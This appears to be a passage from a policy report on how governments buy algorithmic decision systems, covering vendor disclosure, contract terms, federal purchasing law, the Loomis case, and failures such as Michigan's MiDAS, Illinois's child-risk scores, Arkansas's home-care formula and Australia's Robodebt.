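Some vendors were helpful. One told a city about the limits of its autonomous drones, so the city could keep them out of places where they were inaccurate. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of vendors who withheld basic information, often on the grounds that it was their intellectual property. They refused access to training data and models. Some would not reveal whether the training data contained copyrighted material, whether they would train models on the city's data, or how accurate the product was for different demographic groups.

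The last refusal, to give error rates by group, matters most for a decision system. A vendor can give separate rates for men and women, or for Black and white families, without handing over any code. A county that doesn't have those rates can't tell before buying whether false alerts will fall mainly on one group.

A standard disclosure form has not solved the problem. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 questions for vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed sheets. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how informative they were. Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 sheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". More than half of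 the sheets, 21, gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number.

The numbers vendors did give were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test, and none reported results on a public dataset that would have allowed comparison with competitors. These vendors had agreed to fill in the form, so those who refused may well disclose less. The sheets covered many kinds of AI, including chatbots and tools for processing permits, so the proportions might be different for scoring systems alone.

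Hana's city had the same problem after buying a gunshot detector, a system that listens for shots and alerts the police. Her department wanted to check that it was still working well, but the vendor neither shared any evaluations nor explained how to do one, so the staff had to develop their own measures. This is difficult because a missed shot may leave no trace in the records, and officers who find nothing at the scene can't be sure the alert was false. Police officers, residents and hospital staff would each know about some of the shots the system missed.

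Employees disagreed about who should do this testing. Seven thought vendors should monitor and audit their own products. Hugo, a chief information officer, preferred that the city do it, partly because vendors could report selectively. Johnson and colleagues lean towards Hugo's view because they think city staff are better placed to represent residents, although many cities lack the staff for it.

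Rebecca, an IT director, had more control than most because she had the authority to refuse a purchase; technical skill had little to do with it. Her city council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review before any purchase. One vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under the policy, and she refused to buy the product. Reviewers in some other cities asked similar questions but could only advise, and purchases went ahead although the vendors had not met those cities' standards.

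### What state contracts contain

After signing, a city or state can insist only on what the contract or the law gives it. The Federation of American Scientists article describes Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari's analysis of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classified 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%.

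At those shares, a contract with 200 provisions would have about 154 of boilerplate, 11 on transparency, six on cybersecurity and five on fairness and accountability. Five could be enough if they gave the agency error rates by group and a right to leave the contract. The percentages don't show how strong the provisions are, or how many contracts have none. The article is also vague about its sample size, giving it as "thousands" of contracts in one place and over 1,000 in another.

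The figures fit with what the city employees described. Weak terms can last a long time, because some of the state contracts run for ten years or more. Kim and Kesari want states to adopt standard clauses on responsible AI. Several of the seven cities had already borrowed wording from a model agreement that the GovAI Coalition publishes.

### The federal preference for commercial products

The law encourages federal agencies to buy what companies already sell, even though these agencies have more money and lawyers than a city. In *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) trace a statutory preference for private suppliers to 1979. They explain that White House guidance allows agencies to develop their own products or services only to perform an "inherently governmental function".

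The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 went further by favouring products already on the market. Agencies have to research what companies sell and, as far as practicable, write their requirements so that a commercial product can meet them. Suppose a federal agency planning a tool asks its social workers what the score should predict, and they choose an outcome no existing product covers. The agency can still pay for custom software, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did for its survey project, but the law pushes it to consider first whether a different requirement would do.

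The legal category of off-the-shelf items is narrower than that of commercial products because vendors must supply off-the-shelf items unmodified. A hotline score that a vendor had retrained for one agency would probably not count as off-the-shelf. It might still count as a commercial product, because that category allows minor changes and the kinds of changes the vendor customarily makes for other buyers.

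Licences add to the vendor's control. The federal purchasing rules in force before 2025 required agencies to acquire commercial software under the licence the vendor customarily offered the public, if that licence was consistent with federal law and met the government's needs. Such a licence lets the buyer use the software but seldom lets them inspect or change the model, as with the colleges' early warning systems.

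President Trump strengthened the preference for commercial products in April 2025. Executive Order 14275 called for simplifying the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, by removing the parts that no statute required. Order 14271, signed the next day, required officials to justify in writing any plan to buy something non-commercial.

Regulators then rewrote the rulebook part by part, and agencies adopted the new text through temporary departures from the old rules. *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (Koses, 2026) covers the version that the General Services Administration has used since 3 November 2025. The new part on commercial products is meant to make buying faster, simpler and closer to commercial practice. It keeps the 1994 Act, the statutory preference and the legal category of off-the-shelf items. The agency was still amending this text in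 April 2026, and it stays in force until the agency withdraws it or regulators write it into the permanent rules.

That April amendment also shows that the federal government can impose its own terms on commercial vendors. Following another executive order, Koses told contracting officers to add a clause against "racially discriminatory DEI activities" to most new contracts, including those for commercial products, and to make every effort to add it to existing ones by 24 July. If a contractor refused, the officer was to consider ending the contract. The clause does not concern software, but it requires contractors to open their books and records so that officials can check compliance. No city in the interviews had such leverage over a vendor.

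Cohen and colleagues think the preference for private suppliers makes sense for desks and personal computers. They blame it for some of the lock-in and secrecy that agencies face with digital systems, though they accept that some of these problems would arise under any arrangement. Their paper leaves out the cost of running its proposals, a large omission because saving money is one of the main reasons for buying finished products.

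### When a purchase sets policy

If design choices determine how an agency treats people, a purchasing department may be the wrong place to make them. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, develop this into a legal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Choices about a decision system's goals, data and errors set public policy.
2. Ordinary procurement leaves those choices to the vendor, with little or no input from the agency or the public.
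3. When a public body sets policy, it owes the public reasons, informed by expertise, and a chance to take part.
4. An agency that adopts such a system therefore owes a reasoned and public process for the policy choices inside it.

A food stamp case from 2002 illustrates the claim that design sets policy. The US Department of Agriculture used software to look for fraud in food stamp payments, and it barred several grocers who served Muslim East African communities. The department objected to large purchases made minutes apart and to payments in whole dollars. A newspaper reporter found ordinary explanations for both. Women without cars shopped together and bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat to freeze, and many ordered meat by price rather than weight. Applying one definition of suspicious shopping to everyone was a decision about how to treat these communities, whether or not anybody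 at the department saw it that way.

Default settings can also determine policy. Amazon sold police a face-matching product, Rekognition, with a default similarity threshold of 80%. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that, at this setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon's documentation recommended at least 99% for many police uses. A police department could change the threshold itself, but one that kept the default would have accepted Amazon's balance between missed suspects and false matches.

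Mulligan and Bamberger rely mainly on a 2018 study by the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman to show that agencies leave such choices to vendors. Brauneis and Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programmes to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had made it. Most agencies had no access to the model or its design, and most had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success. Only one of the 16 courts asked about a particular risk assessment tool provided any information.

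Some agencies refused requests on grounds such as trade secrecy, so an unanswered request does not always mean that an agency knows nothing. The missing records of purpose are stronger evidence, because an agency doesn't need a vendor's permission to write down why it is buying something. The one full answer came from a county that had commissioned its own system, which suggests that collaborative development may have helped, although a single case can't show that it was the reason.

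Procurement law does little to fill this gap, according to Mulligan and Bamberger. Its purpose is to secure a good price and fair competition, and generally only losing bidders can challenge a decision. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments, but it exempts contracts and internal management. In 1969, an official advisory body recommended dropping the exemption for contracts. The Department of Agriculture voluntarily consulted the public on such matters for 42 years, until it ended the practice in 2013.

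The claim that policy requires reasons comes from American administrative law. A court can strike down a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has not examined the relevant facts and explained how they led to its choice. Mulligan and Bamberger's closest precedent is *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974). The parole board had published a table that gave a range of months in prison based on the severity of the offence and a score for the prisoner. The board called the table general guidance, but a federal appeals court held that it affected parole decisions so much that the board should have consulted the public before adopting it. A hotline score with a compulsory review at 80 narrows a screener's discretion in much the same way.

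A county can let a vendor design a system and still decide policy itself. If the county compares a product that predicts removal with one that predicts hospital treatment for injuries, and explains publicly why it prefers the second, it has made the policy choice even though it designed neither. Mulligan and Bamberger can accept this, since they object to buying without deliberation, not to buying as such.

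The argument's other weakness is legal. The Administrative Procedure Act applies to federal agencies, but states, counties and cities have their own rules, which may require less. Even for federal agencies, the statute exempts contracts, and the Internal Revenue Service has maintained that its data models are internal enforcement policy that needs no public comment. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for how agencies should behave than as a prediction of what a court would order.

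The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* summarises proposals for agencies to share a pool of technical experts, publish assessments of a system's likely effects, and favour designs that let staff see and question the choices built into them. One model for the pool was 18F, the government technology team, which the Trump administration closed in March 2025.

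### State v. Loomis

Mulligan and Bamberger open with a criminal case in which nobody could establish what choices the vendor had made. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sold for estimating the risk of reoffending. He complained, among other things, that the tool took gender into account.

The state replied that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a "norming" group of the same gender. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers and receive the same raw score, which is higher than 55% of the scores in the men's group and 85% of those in the women's. On a scale of ten equal bands, he would be in the sixth and she in the ninth. If the vendor compared both with one mixed group, they would be in the same band. There are arguments for either method, because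 women reoffend less often than men, but the choice affects who a judge sees as dangerous.

When the case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, the courts still could not determine how COMPAS used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had discussed the question when it bought the tool. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyers accepted that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question". But they advised against taking this case, partly because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", which the vendor had kept secret. The court declined to hear the case in June 2017, leaving the constitutional question unanswered.

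The Wisconsin court had allowed judges to keep using COMPAS. It reasoned that including gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him. Mulligan and Bamberger reply that under the US Constitution, greater accuracy alone does not justify treating men and women differently.

The court did limit how judges could use the scores. It required reports containing them to include a warning that the tool compared defendants with a national sample and that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The warning also had to cover the model's secrecy, the need to monitor and update it, and research suggesting it might rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

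Before Loomis complained, Wisconsin had reason to know that local validation was missing, because a report to the state had stressed the need for it. In 2007, two researchers who reviewed COMPAS for California's prison service similarly warned that formulas derived from people on probation in New York might not work for Californian prisoners. They found that the tool gave consistent results, but they saw little evidence that it measured what it was supposed to, and they recommended against using it.

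The warning to judges was better than no warning, but it left the problem to people who were badly placed to solve it. A judge who reads that no Wisconsin validation study exists doesn't learn whether the defendant's score is too high or too low, or by how much. The state could have found out by comparing past scores with later arrests, although arrests also depend on where police patrol. Mulligan and Bamberger observe that nobody knows whether judges understand what the lack of local validation implies.

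### Delay, secrecy and technical detail

The practical objection to a fuller process is that procurement is already slow. Olivia dealt with an employee who had found a vendor and did not want to issue a request for proposals that would "take months". If a formal purchase also involved public hearings, more employees would use a purchasing card instead. Delay can also hurt the public, because the county's current way of choosing which calls to investigate may be worse than the product it is considering.

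Some of the seven cities dealt with this by sorting purchases by risk instead of price. For a low-risk product, a reviewer told Johnson and colleagues, "I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!" Riskier products got a longer review. A tool that summarises meetings would pass quickly, while a hotline score would get the longer review. Spending several months on questions is reasonable when the contract may last ten years and the product affects who gets a visit from an investigator.

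Vendors have a reasonable claim to some secrecy, since a company that has spent years on a model does not want competitors to copy it. They also told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about legal risk and about how readers would interpret what they disclosed. The coalition posts many of the FactSheets online, where they serve partly as advertising, and this adds to these worries. One official found that a vendor gave franker answers, including imperfect ones, once it trusted that the city was not trying to catch it out.

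This is a good argument for letting vendors disclose some things privately to the agency, but not for withholding them from the agency. Most of what a county needs to know, such as the outcome the model predicts and its error rates for each group, would do little to help a competitor copy the software. Whether vendors should be able to keep this information from the public is harder to settle, because a parent who wants to challenge a score can't dispute figures that only the county has seen.

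Policy is also difficult to separate from technical detail. A public body can't hold a hearing on every line of code, and many officials would agree with the finance specialist who told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming". Mulligan and Bamberger suggest two tests from court decisions. One is whether a choice limits what the agency's staff can later decide. The other is whether it reflects a value judgement that neither the law nor technical knowledge settles. They cite a case about dangerous animals in which regulations called for "appropriate" fencing and officials set a fixed height of eight feet, a number that could not be derived from the word "appropriate".

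The tests work well in clear cases. Setting a threshold of 80 for compulsory review is a policy decision because it limits screeners and reflects a view about how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid missing one child. Choosing a company to host the database normally isn't a policy decision. But small technical decisions can have large effects. Allegheny County's faulty database queries returned zeros for facts about some families, and a developer who deliberately counted missing records as zero could alter scores in a similar way while believing the change was only routine data cleaning.

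For changes like these, the county could judge an update by its results instead of trying to classify the code. Before accepting the update, it could ask the vendor to score last year's calls with the old and new versions and count how many families cross the threshold. If three in 1,000 do, a supervisor can read their files. If 150 do, the update has changed whom the county investigates, and the people responsible for that policy should decide whether to accept the update.

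## What has gone wrong with bought decision systems?

A faulty decision system can harm thousands of people before anyone counts its mistakes. Michigan bought software that accused people of benefit fraud, Illinois bought risk scores for children, and Arkansas licensed a formula that set hours of home care. All three systems led to news coverage or court cases. The records show fairly well who made which choice, and the agencies themselves made some of the worst ones.

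### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In August 2011, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to adapt its off-the-shelf product GenTax for unemployment claims. The agency called the new system MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) and opened it to claimants in October 2013.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling on a suit by five claimants, Judge David Lawson set out how MiDAS handled fraud. He called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules, and could go through the whole process without a person:

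1. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers said they had paid, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If the claimant did not answer in time, or chose certain multiple-choice options, MiDAS recorded that she had committed fraud.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
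5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it began collecting. It took her tax refunds first, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. It classified a claimant who chose the wrong option as guilty even if she also said she had not meant to give false information. The questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

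Some of the discrepancies were not real either. When an employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, the agency's policy was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a period. A man might earn $6,500 in five weeks, lose his job and claim benefits for the next eight. Spread over all 13 weeks, his earnings come to $500 a week, so he appears to have been working while he claimed. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. MiDAS calculated that it had overpaid her by $362 in each of those 13 weeks, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824.

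Many people did not know they had been accused. The agency often sent questionnaires a year or more after someone had stopped claiming benefits, to an old address or an online account they had no reason to check. Patti Jo Cahoo didn't answer hers, and the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380. Kristen Mendyk had moved before the letters went out, and she lost $5,983.71 in tax refunds and wages over about two years.

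### How often was MiDAS wrong?

A state review released in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The review covered people whom MiDAS had accused, so it doesn't show how much fraud the system missed. A wrong fraud finding also doesn't always mean that the payment was correct. Mendyk, for example, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

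Congressman Sander Levin called the system "completely reckless" and demanded a review of the remaining cases, according to Michigan Public (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was by then working through about 28,000 more findings from 2013 to 2015. It reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed so far that year. Staff had apparently had some part in these cases, which may explain the lower figure. Their involvement helped less than one might hope, probably because the agency expected them to apply the same logic trees. An examiner who had to treat an unanswered letter as fraud would reach the same result as the computer.

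Bridge Michigan, a news site, puts the number of people with valid claims whom the system flagged at 40,000.

### Who designed the rules?

The agency wrote the logic trees, and one of its managers testified that the agency alone controlled them. FAST turned the trees into code, configured almost every part of MiDAS and produced the templates for letters and questionnaires. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had also helped with the wording.

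The agency hired a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, to help write the request for proposals and later to manage the project. CSG recommended spreading people's earnings. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it "too punitive on the claimant". But CSG wanted MiDAS only to recommend decisions, which an examiner would review. The examiner would need a manager's approval to depart from a recommendation, much like the rule on Allegheny County's hotline. CSG also wanted a clearer questionnaire that stated how much money was at stake. The agency did not follow this advice.

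In a 2021 ruling in the same suit, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the judge examined the request for proposals that CSG had helped to write. The request called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". So the agency specified the most harmful feature of MiDAS before it chose a vendor, and a company that offered to keep an examiner in charge might have scored lower for doing so.

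Some people at the agency could see the problem. Its examiners' reluctance to find fraud was a kind of professional judgement, but the consultants treated it as an obstacle. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The claimants were suing Geskey at the time, so he had a reason to distance himself from MiDAS, and the record doesn't establish which director he had warned. But Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in 2014, did switch off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

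She still defended the practice. In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the agency had broken those rules.

### Who paid for the mistakes?

Michigan agreed to suspend collections and review the automated findings to end an earlier lawsuit. The state later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer. In 2022 it paid $20 million to settle a class action.

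The suit by Cahoo and the others tested whether the vendors could be liable too. FAST argued that it had done what the agency told it. The judge rejected this argument in 2021, partly because FAST had promised in its contract that its templates would comply with state and federal law. Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The ruling allowed the claims against both companies to continue, but did not find them liable.

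In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the officials, Geskey and Moffett-Massey, were immune from the suit. The district court had refused to let the claimants represent everyone affected, so the appeal concerned only the four remaining claimants. They had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and the state had sent notices and offered appeals before it took any money. The judges found no earlier case that clearly prohibited this process. They did not decide whether the letters were constitutional. The claims against the two companies were still pending.

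MiDAS stayed in use for other work. In its reply to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed an aging system and "vendor dependence" for its difficulty making necessary changes. The agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million.

### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

Eckerd Connects, a non-profit organisation, developed Rapid Safety Feedback in Hillsborough County, Florida, and used it in the child-welfare services it ran there. According to the Chronicle of Social Change, it used the tool to find children who could safely go home only if caseworkers watched the family more closely. Florida later adopted the tool statewide, and Oklahoma, Maine and Connecticut also adopted it.

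The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services signed contracts with Eckerd and its commercial partner, MindShare Technology, that began in September 2015, according to the department's report to a federal court, *Second Triannual Interim Status Report on the B.H. Implementation Plan* (2017). The department's director, George Sheldon, who had worked closely with Eckerd as an official in Florida, awarded the work without competitive bids. *OEIG Slams DCFS and Former Director George Sheldon* (Kraft and Allen, 2017) summarises a state inspector general's finding that the department had mismanaged no-bid contracts by processing them as grants, but it doesn't mention Eckerd. Without competing bids, nobody had to compare the product with an alternative or explain why it suited Illinois. In its contract papers, Eckerd pointed to "remarkable" results in Hillsborough County.

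The software searched the department's files and gave each child reported to the state hotline a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury within two years. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the *Chicago Tribune*'s findings from state records that more than 4,100 children received a probability of 90% or higher, and that 369 of them, all under nine, received 100%. Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who was found dead in April 2017 after at least ten investigations by the department, had not received a high score.

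Read literally, the scores meant that at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would die or be severely injured within two years. Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched those of children who had come to serious harm, and were never meant as probabilities. It said the wording on the department's website had been "confusing". WCBU's *DCFS Ends Predictive Program* (2017) reports that Eckerd regretted language suggesting that it could predict the probability of harm.

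The distinction matters most when the outcome is rare. Eckerd said that it had analysed more than 150,000 cases over two years, so the 4,100 were less than 3% of the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 150 of 150,000 children came to serious harm and that 120 of them were among the 4,100 with high scores. Then 80% of the children who came to harm would have had high scores, but only about 3% of the children with high scores would have come to harm. A supervisor might find such a list useful for choosing which files to reread, but a caseworker who believed that each child on it had a 90% chance of death or injury would have to set aside all other work.

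Illinois sent the alerts to caseworkers. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) explains that they should have gone to supervisors, because frontline staff had no training on the system. Eckerd said it recommended leaving the scores to experienced professionals trained on its model, who would review cases with the caseworkers.

The data also contained entry errors by staff, and some information was missing. State rules required the department to erase reports that investigators had classed as unfounded, so a family with several such reports might look like one that nobody had ever reported. Anyone who managed the department's records would have known about this rule, and a regional expert could have told Eckerd about it before it fitted or applied a model. The department later considered asking for a change in the law so that it could keep records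 of unproven allegations, according to the Associated Press (2017).

A new director, Beverly Walker, dropped the tool in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The contracts would have ended the next month anyway. The programme had cost about $366,000. The department found it harder to leave MindShare, whose platform also held the dashboards it used to track other court-ordered reforms. It was looking into building its own replacement, but the children's lawyers in the case doubted that it could do so by January.

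Walker was surely right to stop sending those alerts to caseworkers, but her reason for distrusting the model is weaker. Several missed deaths can't establish what share of such cases the model catches, because even a good model misses some. Eckerd's claim that accurate data would have produced different results is just as hard to assess. To test both claims, someone would have had to score several years of closed Illinois cases, using only what the files contained at the time, and count how many of the harmed children received high scores. The department could have asked for that test before it sent the first alert.

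### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That year the state introduced a system in which a nurse filled in a long questionnaire and an algorithm used about 60 of the items to put each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. The state licensed the algorithm from interRAI, an international network of health researchers, and a software vendor wrote the code.

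Some people lost a large part of their care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. When people asked why, nurses could say little more than that the computer had decided.

A lawsuit revealed two coding errors. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems caused by diabetes. The code also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Officials could not explain the cuts because nobody in the department understood the whole system. Knowledge of it was split between the researchers, who knew the formula, and the vendor, who knew the code. The nurses, who knew the patients, could no longer change the hours.

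Correct code would not have solved everything. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who represented recipients, described an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was technically accurate, but the formula could treat it as a sign of lower need. A home-care nurse would have seen that the result made no sense. Correct code could also have cut many people's hours, since the state wanted to replace nurses' discretion with a uniform formula. One argument for doing so is that two nurses may give similar patients different hours. But when the state removed the nurses' discretion, it left no one able to correct an obvious mistake.

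A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. The next year the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order protecting several recipients from the algorithm, because the department had adopted the new rule without properly telling the public about the change. A state judge struck down the rule in 2018, and Arkansas later moved to a different system. The state courts required roughly the public process that Mulligan and Bamberger want when governments buy software that contains policy choices, although the courts relied on Arkansas's own rule-making law.

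### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system had misidentified his crumpled crisp packet as a gun. The school district had bought the system from Omnilert, whose software scans security camera footage and alerts people to possible weapons.

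The district's safety staff had looked at the images, seen no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for more officers. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, since its role was to send a possible threat to a person for checking.

That describes the software's job fairly, but it does little to defend the whole arrangement. Guns at schools are so rare that even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts, so the district had to make sure that a cancellation reached everyone who had seen the alert. A school secretary or police officer could have explained who rings whom in an emergency, and a drill with a harmless object might have shown that a cancellation could miss some of those people. The incident can't show how accurate the detector is in general. To measure that, the district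 would need to count the detector's alerts and the guns that staff found by other means.

### Which of these faults come from buying?

One way to sort the causes is by whether each fault would probably have occurred if the agency had written the same software itself.

| Fault | Best example | Would it probably remain with in-house software? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency cannot see how the model works | Rapid Safety Feedback in New Hampshire | No, if the agency keeps its own documentation |
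| The agency depends on the vendor for changes | MiDAS | Partly; old in-house systems are also hard to change |
| The agency relies on results from elsewhere | Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois | Less often, but it can still skip a test |
| The code does not match the intended formula | Arkansas | Yes |
| The rule itself is wrong | MiDAS | Yes |
| Staff can no longer correct a result | MiDAS and Arkansas | Yes |
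| People cannot find out the reason or appeal in time | MiDAS and Arkansas | Yes |
| Alerts go to the wrong people, or cancellations don't reach them | Illinois and Baltimore County | Yes |

The clearest evidence that a buyer may not know how its system works comes from New Hampshire, which also bought Rapid Safety Feedback. Feathers (2021), in *Child welfare predictive analytics systems*, published the state's reply to a public records request for details of its child-welfare models. The health department replied that it did not know "the details of how the program works" because the model was proprietary. An agency that doesn't know this can't explain a score to a parent. The Loomis case raised a similar problem, because nobody outside the company knew how COMPAS used gender. The reply doesn't show that New Hampshire's scores were wrong.

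Hidden logic explains little of what happened in Michigan, so critics are wrong to use MiDAS as an example of a secret vendor algorithm. The agency knew that an unanswered questionnaire would produce a finding of fraud, because it had written that rule itself. Its own programmers could have coded the same rule and sent the same letters, as the Australian government showed when it averaged people's incomes in its Robodebt scheme.

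Buying did spread responsibility in Michigan among several organisations. CSG wrote recommendations but set no policy, FAST wrote the code but said it was following orders, and the agency's director said she was unaware of any issues. Similarly, Illinois blamed Eckerd's model, and Eckerd blamed the state's data. It can also be unclear which of two departments in the same agency is responsible, but a contract gives each side a document to point to and a financial reason not to accept blame. In Michigan, it took years of litigation just to establish that a court could consider the vendors' share of the responsibility.

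The Illinois case is only moderate evidence that buyers suffer when they skip local tests, because nobody has published what such a test would have found. Epic's first sepsis model is better evidence, since researchers measured its accuracy at multiple hospitals. The Illinois case does show that local data are not enough by themselves, because Eckerd's software used the department's own files and its problems came partly from information missing from those files.

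A test would also have been easy in Michigan. If 93% of automatic findings were wrong, an experienced examiner who checked 20 of them by hand would probably have found 18 or 19 errors. That might have taken a few days, and the contract didn't prevent it, since staff could open the files. Whoever had written the code, the agency could have checked these findings before anyone lost a tax refund because of MiDAS.

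Buying its decision system probably made a common kind of error harder for Arkansas to find. The state had licensed a formula from one organisation and code from another, so checking the code against the formula required people from both. Allegheny County, which had commissioned its tool, could find and disclose the database error itself.

### Failures that become public

These cases came to light because someone had a reason and the means to expose them. Michigan's claimants had lost money and found lawyers. A newspaper obtained Illinois's scores through a public records request after children had died. Nobody has a reason to sue over a bought system that works tolerably well for ten years, and few agencies publish reports on systems that run without serious problems. Four bad cases therefore can't show how often bought systems fail, or whether they fail more often than systems agencies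 build themselves.

Some failures also remain hidden. A person whom MiDAS accused eventually found money missing from her tax refund, but a family that a risk score wrongly places at the bottom of a list may never learn that the list exists. The other states that adopted Rapid Safety Feedback could have had better results than Illinois, perhaps because they kept fuller records or sent the scores to trained reviewers. They could equally have had the same problems without a newspaper asking for the data.

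## When is buying the better choice?

After Michigan's fraud findings and Arkansas's home-care cuts, a county might decide to write its own hotline score. It would need people to design the score, maintain it for ten years and protect the records behind it. Many counties have nobody who can do any of this.

### One product, many customers

A vendor can spread the cost of development across its customers. Suppose a hotline score costs $2 million to develop and $400,000 a year to run, repair and keep secure (these figures are invented). A county that builds its own would spend $4 million over five years. A vendor with 40 county customers might spend $8 million, because its product has to work with 40 sets of records, but that is $200,000 per county. The vendor could charge each county $600,000 and still save it $3.4 million.

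A vendor can keep a permanent team to maintain the software. If a county builds its own model and the only analyst who understands it leaves, somebody will still have to adjust the software as the county's databases change. A vendor that finds a security flaw can send one fix to all its customers. It can also deliver a finished product within months, which matters if the county is currently making poor choices about which calls to investigate.

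When the outcome is rare, the best reason to buy may be that a vendor can test the software on more cases. If three children a year in one county die or suffer severe injuries after a call to the hotline, the county would need about 33 years of records to reach the minimum of 100 cases for a validation study. A vendor with 50 similar counties would have 150 cases in one year.

These benefits are real, but buyers don't always get them. A vendor may keep most of the savings, especially once its customers are locked in. A security flaw in a shared product exposes every customer until they receive the fix. Pooled test results can hide a model's poor performance in one county. Vendors also don't always test widely, and the FactSheets showed that they don't always disclose their results.

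The county also has to do some work itself whether it buys or builds, such as local validation and training screeners. If that work costs $500,000, buying comes to $1.1 million and building to $4.5 million, so buying is still far cheaper. The savings from buying shrink for a national agency whose benefit rules no other customer shares.

The cost advantage of buying can shrink with heavy use. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments choosing language models, notes that a bought model costs little at first but the bill grows with every use. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents a case, a county with 20,000 calls a year would pay $2,000. A national agency checking 50 million payments a year would pay $5 million, which might be more than it would cost to maintain its own system.

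### Robodebt, a scheme the government designed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an agency can design its own system and still adopt an unlawful and inaccurate rule. Staff at the Department of Human Services devised the scheme in 2014 to recover overpaid benefits. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, explains how it worked in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

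Australians on benefits declare their income each fortnight, and the law bases their payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds the totals that employers report, often for a whole year. The department had long compared these totals with the income people declared. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the cases that looked most like overpayments. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

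Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The software prompted people to explain any mismatch online. If someone didn't reply, or agreed that the employer's total was right, it generally divided the total evenly among the fortnights, much as MiDAS did with weeks in Michigan. It then recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit. Someone who had worked for only part of the year could therefore receive a false debt after confirming a correct total.

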